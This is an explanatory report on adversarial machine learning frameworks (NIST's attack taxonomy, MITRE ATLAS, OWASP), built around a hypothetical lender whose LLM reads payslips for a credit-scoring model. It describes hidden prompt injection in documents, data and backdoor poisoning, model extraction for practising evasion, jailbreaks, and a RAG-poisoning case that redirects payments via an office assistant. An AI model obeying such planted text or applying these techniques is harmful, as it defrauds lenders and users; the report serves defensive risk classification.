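# Adversarial risk frameworks for organisations that run both classical machine learning and large language models

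## Two kinds of AI system and four kinds of security document

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and of the defences against them. Its early examples come from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning of training data to 2006. The target was software that generated signatures for computer worms, and spam filters followed in 2008. Much of the later work dealt with models that sort or score things, such as image classifiers and malware detectors. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, organisations have added systems built on large language models (LLMs), which attackers target in different ways. A bank or an insurer may now run both kinds of system, with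 one feeding the other, and its staff have to work out which of several overlapping security documents apply to each part.

Predictive AI, or classical machine learning, means models, such as fraud classifiers, that output a score, a class or a forecast from input data. Generative AI means models, such as LLMs, that produce new text, images or code. An agent is a system, usually built on an LLM, that can call tools and take actions. In a mixed system, predictive and generative models pass data or decisions to each other. For security, the type of model matters more than the task it performs. Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks such as sentiment analysis. An LLM used this way is still open to the attacks that work on LLMs.

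### How common each kind is

In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that predictive AI still dominated most industrial applications, although business use of generative AI was rising. They gave no figure, and later surveys suggest that their statement soon became outdated, at least in finance.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 352 financial firms, run from October 2025 to January 2026. Of these firms, 75% were at least piloting classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents. Among banks and other traditional institutions, generative AI was slightly more common than classical methods, at 75% against 73%. The underlying counts imply that at least 159 of the 352 firms, or 45%, were at least piloting both, because the two groups would otherwise add up to more than the whole sample.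 The adoption figures do not show how many of those firms pass an LLM's output into a predictive model. The firms volunteered and reported their own progress, and a relatively high share of them were smaller institutions.

The newest British figures are for AI systems rather than firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of 196 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models (the large general-purpose models that underlie most LLM products) made up 17% of use cases.

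That is a steep rise, but its exact size is doubtful. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the respondents and the questions both changed between the two editions. Most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the systems reported. Counting systems also gives a meeting summariser the same weight as a credit model that scores every loan application, so predictive AI could be a minority of systems and still make most of the decisions that matter to customers.

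Outside finance, official statistics don't cleanly separate classical machine learning from LLMs. In 2025, 11.8% of EU enterprises used AI to analyse written language and 8.8% used it to generate written or spoken language, according to Eurostat figures reported in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Both older classifiers and LLMs can analyse text, and a firm that uses an LLM to read invoices would presumably report that use as analysis.

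### A lender with three models

A hypothetical lender uses both kinds of system to process online applications for personal loans. The applicant fills in a form and uploads recent payslips. An LLM, the extraction model, reads each payslip and returns the applicant's income. A gradient-boosted model, the scoring model, estimates the probability of default from that income and the other fields on the form, such as existing debts and time at the current address. The lender's rules turn the probability into an approval, a refusal or a referral to a caseworker. Another LLM, the letter model, then drafts a letter explaining the decision.

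Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance classifies gradient-boosted trees as classical machine learning and lists credit underwriting among its common applications. In the Centre's sample, 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling.

This lender's scoring model and its LLM are quite different targets for an attacker. The scoring model accepts a fixed row of features, say thirty numbers and categories. An attacker can alter the values but cannot add a field, and the lender can check each value against a permitted range. The LLM reads payslips, which have no such limits and vary in layout between employers. That variety is a good reason to use an LLM, but the LLM receives the lender's instruction and the applicant's document as one stretch of text,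 in which nothing reliably separates the two.

The outputs also differ. At worst, the scoring model returns a wrong number between 0 and 1. The letter model can return any text, including a promise that the lender never authorised, or another customer's details if it has access to them. The lender can, and probably should, restrict the extraction model's answer to a numeric field, but the income it returns could still be false.

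The two kinds of system also differ in who can repair the model. The lender trained the scoring model on its own past loans, so if someone tampers with those records, it can retrain the model once it has found and deleted the bad rows. It almost certainly did not train its LLMs. Training a foundation model from scratch takes so much computing that only a few specialised firms do it, and 63% of the firms in the Cambridge sample had built internal workflows on external foundation models. A lender in that position can rewrite its prompts, filter inputs and outputs, or change supplier, but the core model belongs to someone else.

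The lender may not control when that model changes. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this Bank of England and FCA advisory group discuss vendor updates that arrive at short notice and that firms can do little about. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, against 24% for third-party systems. The split between in-house and third-party systems does not exactly match the split between predictive and generative ones, since a lender can also buy a ready-made credit score.

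Finally, an LLM may have tools that let it search company databases, browse the web or run commands in a terminal, whereas a scoring model only returns a number. An attacker who steers such an agent can use whatever access its owner gave it. So far, most financial firms keep that access narrow. Among the full-survey respondents in the UK, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The lender's extraction model has no tools, but it can still do damage because the lender's software passes its answer straight to the scoring model.

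### Five attacks, and a correct score on a false income

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a model gives the wrong output. Given a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for some *x′* close to *x* for which *f(x′)* is the output the attacker wants. For example, an applicant might discover that the scoring model's trees split at twelve months' residence, then turn a refusal into an approval by changing the declared move-in date by three weeks.

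Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data or model weights so that the model misbehaves later. For example, a dishonest broker could get fabricated loans into the lender's records as "repaid", and the next version of the scoring model would then favour applicants who resemble the fictitious borrowers.

A privacy attack uses a model to recover information about its training data. An outsider might compare the scores for slightly different versions of one person's record and infer that this person once borrowed from the lender. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model itself. For example, a fraud ring could submit thousands of invented applications, record the decisions and use them to train a copy on which it can practise evasion without interference. Vassilev and colleagues also class model extraction as a privacy attack, because researchers in the field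 use "privacy" for the secrecy of models as well as of personal data. A conventional security team would more likely call it a breach of confidentiality.

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text is in a document or other data that the model reads. For example, a payslip could contain a sentence telling the model to report a higher monthly income.

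The applicant could set that sentence in white type on a white background, or put it in a layer of the file that ordinary viewers do not display. A caseworker who opened the payslip would see a genuine document with the true income. If the lender's software gives the extraction model the file's text rather than an image of the page, the model also receives the hidden sentence and may return the higher figure.

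The lender computes *f(g(d), z)*, where *d* is the payslip, *g* is the extraction model, *z* is the remaining fields and *f* is the scoring model. The attacker replaces *d* with a doctored payslip *d′*, so that the extracted income *g(d′)* is too high, and leaves *f* and *z* unchanged. The scoring model works correctly on this false input and returns the same score it would give an honest applicant with the higher income.

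This is awkward for whoever checks the scoring model. The model's weights are intact, its accuracy on past loans has not changed, and the income it receives is ordinary, so a filter for strange inputs would not flag it. From outside the lender, the applicant changed an input and got a wrong decision, which fits the definition of evasion well enough. But the team that owns the scoring model could reply, with some justification, that nobody attacked their model.

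Applicants could instead forge the visible figure, which lenders have long experience with, but a caseworker can at least see that figure and question it. The natural check against a hidden figure is to compare the extracted income with an independent source, such as the salary payments in the applicant's bank account. That check takes place between the two models, and no one may be responsible for it unless it is assigned to someone.

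### Who writes the documents, and with what force

The lender's staff can turn to four kinds of document. One kind, the attack taxonomy, defines and classifies attacks. NIST's taxonomy is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and its authors come from NIST, a university, Cisco and the American and British government AI institutes. Following it is voluntary and gives a lender no legal defence. It does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, and it leaves attacks on the platforms underneath AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, is a simpler taxonomy for security practitioners without AI expertise. It sorts attacks into eleven types by technique, regardless of whether the target is predictive or generative.

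An adversary knowledge base catalogues attackers' techniques and links them to cases and mitigations. The best known is ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains on the model of ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe ATLAS as a hierarchy of tactics (what the attacker wants) and techniques (how the attacker gets it), tied to documented incidents, and they consider it particularly useful to cybersecurity professionals. They also discuss the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of critical vulnerabilities with practical advice from OWASP, an international software security organisation. This list mostly concerns LLMs and covers attackers' methods in less depth. No law requires the lender to use either.

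Mitigation guidance sets out the protective steps an organisation should take, usually organised by life-cycle stage or by control. A control is a specific safeguard that someone can assign, implement and audit. Government cybersecurity agencies write much of this guidance for the managers and engineers who build or buy AI systems. One example is the Machine Learning Principles from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Kiribuchi and colleagues observe that guidelines on risk management and secure development generally leave out specific attack methods. A lender could therefore read that it should validate its inputs without learning that a payslip can contain instructions to a language model. Such guidance is usually voluntary, though a customer can write it into a contract.

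Regulator-facing reporting covers the inventories, technical files, test evidence and incident notices that a regulator may ask for or require. Legislators and supervisors write the requirements, and the regulated organisation writes the reports. This is the only one of the four kinds of document backed by law, though its legal force varies. The EU AI Act is legislation, while bank supervisors often rely on statements of what they expect from model risk management, a bank's process for inventorying, validating, monitoring and governing its models.

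The scoring model suits that process better than the LLMs do. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms said their traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. That validation relies on understanding how a model maps inputs to outputs, which they no longer thought workable for the more complex models.

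The FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), and it proposed no new AI rules when it published examples of good practice in October 2026. However, Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its requirements on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a caseworker at the lender caught the hidden sentence before any money was paid out, that might be a near-miss, although it is hard to say whether a single doctored payslip would count as significant.

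## How NIST classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI

The NIST taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) gives names and reference numbers to the attacks a lender might want to record. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The type of system comes first because predictive AI and generative AI have separate chapters, each with its own diagram and list of attacks.

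### The dimensions applied to the lender

The life-cycle stage is either training or deployment. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. After deployment, the attacker usually has to work through the model's inputs and answers. The lender both trains and deploys the scoring model itself. One company typically pre-trains an LLM on text from the internet, and another may fine-tune it for a narrower job, so someone could have poisoned the extraction model long before the lender signed a contract for it.

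Three attacker goals apply to both predictive and generative AI. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about people in the data or about the model. A fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative AI.

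Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attackers of predictive AI and four for attackers of generative AI. Both lists include control over training data, control over the model's parameters, and query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. The predictive list adds control over source code, control over testing data (the inputs that the model receives in use) and "label limit". Although listed as a capability, label limit is a restriction, because the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, a dishonest broker who can submit fictitious loans but cannot alter the repayment records would have to pay off those loans with real money before the lender marked them as repaid. The generative list adds resource control, the ability to alter a document, web page or other material that the model will read while it works.

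A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to see how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know which features the model uses, an assumption that Vassilev and colleagues consider important in finance. Anyone can see many of the scoring model's features in the lender's application form, so even an outsider has some gray-box knowledge. An attacker who guesses which commercial LLM reads the payslips could also pay for access to the same model and practise the attack on it.

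### Attacks on predictive models

Vassilev and colleagues group most attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In the research literature, a white-box evasion attack usually uses optimisation to find a small input change that alters the model's output. A black-box attacker has to search by trial and error, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many is easy when a cloud service answers anyone, but at the lender each query is a loan application with a name and address on it.

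Evasion outside the laboratory can be much cruder. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors say that a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, all made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. If a wig counts as evasion, a forged payslip plausibly does too, although most lenders would call it document fraud.

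Poisoning attacks differ in their effects. Availability poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, and the owner can usually detect it because accuracy drops sharply. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger. A broker could plant good loans in the lender's records that all have amounts ending in 37, and the model might then give better scores to later clients who ask for such an amount. Severi and colleagues, also cited in the taxonomy, planted small triggers in several types of malware classifier, including one that used gradient boosting, as the lender's scoring model does.

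In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model directly. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which several parties train a model together by exchanging updates. A supplier could also deliver a poisoned model.

The privacy attacks include membership inference (finding out whether someone's record was in the training data), model extraction, data reconstruction (recovering the contents of individual records) and property inference (recovering facts about the training data as a whole). A competitor might use property inference to estimate what share of the lender's past borrowers were self-employed.

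Attacks with the same goal can need different defences. Differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one record, puts an upper bound on the success of membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model.

### Attacks on generative models, and why misuse belongs there

Vassilev and colleagues note that an LLM's input mixes instructions and data, and they compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. In their scheme, the system's primary user carries out a direct prompting attack, while a third party carries out an indirect prompt injection, often with the primary user as the victim.

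An attacker can use an indirect injection to harm availability by making the model carry out a long, pointless task before answering, integrity by making it summarise a source falsely, or privacy by making it forward private emails to the attacker. Agents are open to the same injections, and in March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described research on agent security as still in its early stages.

Poisoning also affects generative models, partly because a training dataset may be a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy lapsed domains on that list and replace their content. Some backdoors in pre-trained models survive both fine-tuning and safety training, so a buyer can't assume that adapting a model has removed any backdoors.

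Misuse, the goal found only in the generative branch, means deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a system's use, such as those that stop it from producing harmful content. A foundation model acquires a wide range of abilities in pre-training, including some that its developer tries to suppress with further training and with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that defeats these restrictions.

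The lender's scoring model has no suppressed abilities for an attacker to restore, and no score it could return is harmful in itself. But someone could misuse the letter model by getting it to write phishing emails in the lender's house style, even if every loan decision stayed correct.

People can also use predictive models to do harm, for instance by tracking a former partner with face recognition. But they would be using the model's ordinary function without defeating any restriction on its output, so NIST's definition would not cover them.

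### Counting the identifiers

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives each attack an identifier beginning with "NISTAML". The next two digits normally show the attacker's goal: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse. A third digit identifies the attack, so evasion is NISTAML.022. Supply-chain attacks are numbered .05, although a supply chain is a route into a system, not a goal. Cisco, whose staff co-wrote the taxonomy, explains that the diagrams omit supply-chain attacks because such attacks are not a violation specific to a model.

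NIST's identifiers do not match attacks or categories one to one. Prompt injection has the identifier .018, in the availability range, but is listed under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning has three identifiers, depending on whether it harms availability, harms integrity or comes through a supplier. The index has 16 entries for attacks on predictive AI and 20 for generative AI. Without repeats, there are 15 distinct identifiers for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI. Five are common to both, so there are 23 in all.

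| Branch in the index | Attack identifiers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both | .013 data poisoning; .023 backdoor poisoning; .024 targeted poisoning; .033 membership inference; .051 supply-chain model poisoning | 5 |
| Predictive AI only | .011 model poisoning (availability); .012 clean-label poisoning; .014 energy-latency; .021 clean-label backdoor; .022 evasion; .025 black-box evasion; .026 model poisoning (integrity); .031 model extraction; .032 reconstruction; .034 property inference | 10 |
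| Generative AI only | .015 indirect prompt injection; .018 prompt injection; .027 misaligned outputs; .035 prompt extraction; .036 leaking information from user interactions; .037 training data attacks; .038 data extraction; .039 compromising connected resources | 8 |

In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned training samples. An energy-latency attack uses queries that make the model consume far more time and power than usual.

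Four of the five shared entries are forms of poisoning, and the fifth, membership inference, concerns what was in the training data. None covers an attacker who sends a deployed model a misleading input, which is how the payslip attack works. The lender's two teams would therefore have common numbers for tampering with training, but none for an attack that passes from one model to the other.

Five is probably too low as a measure of the technical overlap between attacks on predictive and generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues index model extraction only under predictive AI, but they write that it also applies to generative AI, include it in the generative diagram and cite a demonstration on commercial LLMs. The index also omits two identifiers used in the generative chapter, .016 for availability attacks through indirect injection and .017 for time-consuming background tasks. Fine-tuning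 circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, has no identifier.

### Evasion on one side, prompt injection on the other

The index lists evasion only under predictive AI and prompt injection only under generative AI. However, a NIST web summary of 24 March 2025 includes evasion among the attacks on generative AI, along with poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks. The introduction to the taxonomy lists the attacks on generative AI as poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

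The web summary may use "evasion" loosely, but there is a technical case for the term. Some jailbreaks use search methods that come directly from evasion attacks on older text classifiers. In the chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues illustrate evasion with an attack on chatbots that spells a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

The difference matters when an LLM does a predictive job. Suppose the lender used an LLM to sort applicants' descriptions of their work into "stable" and "unstable". An applicant with irregular work might find that "independent consultant" gets a better result than "freelancer". Changing an input to get a wrong answer is evasion, but the generative index has no entry for it. The nearest entry is prompt injection (.018), which NIST defines as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Prompt injection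 usually works by overriding the prompt's instructions, which the applicant has not done.

For record-keeping, the lender should probably follow the index, since other documents can cite its numbers. It should not assume its LLMs are safe from evasion just because the generative list omits that attack.

### How the two branches developed

The split is partly historical, because nearly all of the earlier work dealt with models that classify or predict. Barreno and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), sorted attacks by whether they interfered with training, whether they had a specific target, and whether they harmed integrity or availability. Vassilev and colleagues, who set out to unify the field's terminology, cite Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018), a review of a decade of such research, as an earlier framework.

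NIST (2023) released a draft for comment in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. The first full edition has 2023 in its number but came out in January 2024. According to Cisco, it focused on predictive AI and gave only a preliminary account of generative AI.

Most of the 2025 changes were to the generative chapter. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that the new edition separated data poisoning from model poisoning in the supply chain and added sections on agents and benchmarks. The edition also renamed the "abuse" category "misuse". Vassilev told SC Media that the new name would cover a wider range of exploits and match other standards. SC Media lists jailbreaks, data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention under misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection under it.

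The index was also new. The slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) give several reasons for it, including that it lets people refer to attacks precisely and helps companies that build compliance-checking products. Those products would have the same gaps in their numbering as the index.

NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but it seems to have missed that schedule. In mid-November 2026, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report still listed the March 2025 edition and no successor. Since 3 June 2025, the page has also carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index (page x) that NIST may correct in a future revision. Anyone who copies identifiers into a risk register should record which edition they came from.

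### Classifying the payslip

The lender could classify the hidden sentence in the payslip in either branch, depending on which model it treats as the target.

| Dimension | Extraction model as target | Scoring model as target |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Generative | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity |
| Capability | Resource control | Testing data control, exercised through the extraction model |
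| Knowledge | Black-box, or gray-box if the applicant knows which LLM it is | Black-box, or gray-box if the applicant knows which features matter |
| Closest identifier | .015, indirect prompt injection | .022, evasion, or .025, black-box evasion |

The extraction model is the more natural choice, but it is still unclear who its primary user is. The applicant uploads the file through the lender's website, which suggests a direct attack. But the extraction model takes its instructions from the lender's software, and the applicant controls only a document that the model reads. Indirect injection seems the better fit, because the applicant never addresses the model and may not know it exists. The case would be clearer if a dishonest payroll company had hidden the sentence in the payslips of employees who knew nothing about it.

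The label could influence which defences the lender considers. Vassilev and colleagues mention monitoring users and banning those who seem malicious as defences against direct prompting. For indirect injection, they mention filtering instructions out of third-party data and helping the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Many defences work against both, but a lender that thought only about abusive users might not check its documents.

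The label "evasion" fits less well when the scoring model is the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a modified input, similar to the original, that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The applicant does want a different prediction, but the false income might be double the true one, and training the scoring model to resist small input changes would not help against a change that large.

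Vassilev and colleagues come closest to the lender's problem in a short passage on output handling. They warn that when software uses an LLM's output automatically, an attacker who can shape that output may cause violations in downstream applications. Their examples are a web page element and a command that runs without human supervision. They do not mention a predictive model that takes the output as a feature, and the passage has no identifier of its own.

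The lender could enter .015 against the extraction model, cross-reference it to .022 against the scoring model, and describe how the two are connected. Without that description, a reader of the register would see two unrelated attacks, each with its own owner and defence.

### What the taxonomy leaves to others

The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks. If the extraction model misread a smudged payslip and returned ten times the true income, the same false number would reach the scoring model, but there would be no attacker and no identifier to record. The list of attacks is also not meant to be complete. Vassilev and colleagues describe their work as a starting point, and they counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024.

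NIST does not promise a complete defence. Widely used machine learning algorithms have no equivalent of the security proofs available for some cryptography, so developers adopt defences mostly because they appear to work. Many have failed under closer examination. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences against evasion by tailoring attacks to each one.

In their section on risk management, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide whether to build or use an AI system, given the attacks and the weak defences. They set no acceptable level of risk, create no legal duty, and do not tell the lender whether an LLM should read payslips. They refer readers to separate risk profiles for generative AI and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release.

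NIST also explains why testing cannot prove that a model is secure. It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance, however small, of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. According to NIST's summary of a related result, Vassilev later proved in *IEEE Security and Privacy* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Neither result shows how to find the prompt or how long the search would take, so testing can still make an attack too much trouble for most people. A loan applicant who copied a hidden sentence from an internet forum would probably give up sooner than a professional fraud ring.

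Because of these limits, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. One option is to let the model handle that material only through a well-defined interface. Using a numeric field for the extracted income would partly do this, since it would keep commands and free text from reaching the scoring model, but it would not stop a false figure.

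## How MITRE ATLAS and OWASP catalogue attacks

The lender can use NIST's identifiers to name attacks, but its security team will also want to know what steps an attacker takes, whether anyone has used the attack elsewhere and what might stop it. MITRE's knowledge base, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), provides this information. OWASP publishes short lists of weaknesses, with a separate list for each kind of system.

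### How ATLAS is built

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, traces ATLAS to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and others created in 2020. MITRE launched ATLAS under its present name in June 2021. Analysts who can read ATT&CK can also read ATLAS.

The matrix has a column for each tactic and lists the techniques that serve it underneath. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), for example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts includes Datasets and Models. A mitigation is a measure that counters particular techniques, and a case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* adds that the data come in a standard machine-readable format, so security software can import them.

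The July 2026 release has 16 tactics:

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs |
| Initial Access | Get into the AI system |
| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to the model |
| Execution | Run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software |
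| Persistence | Keep a foothold, for instance through poisoned training data |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn about the AI environment from inside |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other systems in that environment |
| Collection | Gather AI artifacts and related information |
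| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target model |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Steal AI artifacts or information about the system |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them |

MITRE links fourteen of these to their counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. CyberDefenders considers them the most important for defending AI, because a security team that thinks only about computers and networks would miss them.

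AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to control over the physical surroundings where a sensor collects its data. It includes indirect access through a product that uses the model, which every applicant to the lender has. AI Attack Staging includes training a stand-in for the target model and preparing misleading data. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this offline, where it is hard to prevent. Once a fraud ring has collected enough of the lender's decisions to copy the scoring model, it can test applications on the copy, and the lender will see nothing more until the ring submits one of them.

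MITRE also tags each technique with the platforms it applies to, including Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. The Enterprise tag is for techniques that concern the organisation more than any model. Acquire Public AI Artifacts has all three AI tags. Search Open Technical Databases, in which an attacker reads a company's published research to learn how it uses AI, has only the Enterprise tag. NIST put predictive and generative attacks in separate chapters, but in ATLAS one entry can be relevant to both of the lender's teams.

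### What the maturity labels mean

In September 2025 MITRE added a field for "technique maturity" to the ATLAS data. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, with three possible values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
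- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

MITRE labels techniques and sub-techniques separately, so their labels can differ. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is "realized", but its sub-technique Datasets is only "demonstrated". Under Search Open Technical Databases, reading preprints is "demonstrated", while reading journals and technical blogs is only "feasible". Attackers have very likely read company blogs, but the labels depend on what people report, and probably nobody has documented an attack in which reading one mattered.

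The website now has a maturity filter. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say that it lets users prioritise emerging threats against mature ones. (CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs research projects with industry.) A lender with a small security team could reasonably start with the "realized" techniques, but the label doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much it would cost. It also describes the technique in general, so if one criminal has used prompt injection against a coding agent, the technique counts as "realized" even if nobody has tried it on a payslip. It is more dangerous when a technique is labelled only "feasible", because the attack could still be very easy to carry out against one particular lender.

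### Evading a classifier, step by step

Attacks on malware classifiers were among the first that MITRE recorded. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes list a new case study called Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks. In such an attack, according to CyberDefenders, the attacker tries to alter a malicious file so that a classifier labels it benign even though it still does the same damage.

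An attacker could use techniques from the matrix in sequence to get a malicious file past a security vendor's detector. Under Reconnaissance, the attacker might find a paper in which the vendor's own staff describe the detector (Search Open Technical Databases). The attacker then obtains sample files, or a public model similar to the vendor's (Acquire Public AI Artifacts), and trains a stand-in for the real detector (Create Proxy AI Model). Next, the attacker changes the malicious file until the stand-in passes it (Craft Adversarial Data). The altered file then gets past the real detector (Evade AI Model).

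Here the evasion serves Defense Evasion, because the attacker wants to go unnoticed while doing something else. In another classical case the same technique comes under Impact. Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's own Azure cloud services, and Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS case study, gives the closing steps:

| Step | Tactic | What the red team did |
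|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Used the target model and its data to craft misleading inputs offline (White-Box Optimization) |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Reached the production model through an exposed API, an interface for other software |
| 7 | AI Attack Staging | Submitted the inputs to check that they worked (Verify Attack) |
| 8 | Impact | Replayed them against the live service (Evade AI Model) |

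The team went from staging to access and back to staging, so the matrix's columns are not a fixed order of events. A fraud ring attacking the lender's scoring model might similarly find a profitable combination of answers on its copy of the model, test it with one small loan, then use it for many. The final evasion would come under Impact, since approval of the loan is the goal.

CyberDefenders opens its guide with what seems to be the same exercise, but says the red team queried the API until it could rebuild a working copy of the model. In the steps above, the team worked from the target model itself. The difference matters to a defender because limiting the number of queries would hinder an attacker who is building a copy but would do little against one who already has the model file. Anyone who draws lessons from a case study should therefore read the original record.

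### False bank details from an office assistant

The LLM case closest to the lender's problem also concerns money. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, describes an attack in which a user asks Copilot for a vendor's bank details and gets a fraudulent answer. The attacker is an outsider who does not need to take over anyone's account. ATLAS lists the case as "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider".

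The attack depends on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the LLM's prompt. ATLAS classifies planting text where Copilot will find it as RAG Poisoning. The instructions in that text are an LLM Prompt Injection, and getting Copilot to use its search function for the attacker is AI Agent Tool Invocation. If the user then pays the wrong account, the loss falls under Impact.

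As in the payslip case, the attacker never interacts with the model directly, and the model's false answer looks ordinary. The employee who acts on it at the victim's company could still telephone the vendor before paying, but the lender's scoring model has no way to check an income.

ATLAS now also covers attacks that do not target models. In SesameOp, a newer case study contributed by Zenity, malware received commands through an OpenAI interface, so its traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. The related ATLAS technique is called AI Service API. The attack did not trick or damage any model, and attackers could use the same method against the lender even if it ran no AI.

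The lender could write up the hidden sentence in the payslip as an ATLAS case study of its own:

1. Under AI Model Access, the applicant reaches the extraction model by uploading a file to the lender's website.
2. Under Execution, the hidden sentence works as an LLM Prompt Injection, and the model returns a false income.
3. Under Impact, the scoring model gives a good score to a bad risk, and the lender pays out.

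The second step fits a little awkwardly, because MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code and a sentence on a payslip is not code in the usual sense. The third fits well, because MITRE's definition of Impact covers business processes that look normal but have been altered to benefit the attacker. The steps come in order, so a reader can see that the injection caused the bad score, which two separate NIST identifiers in a risk register would not show.

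### Growth since 2021

MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) release notes give 30 techniques and 13 case studies. The matrix has since more than tripled:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

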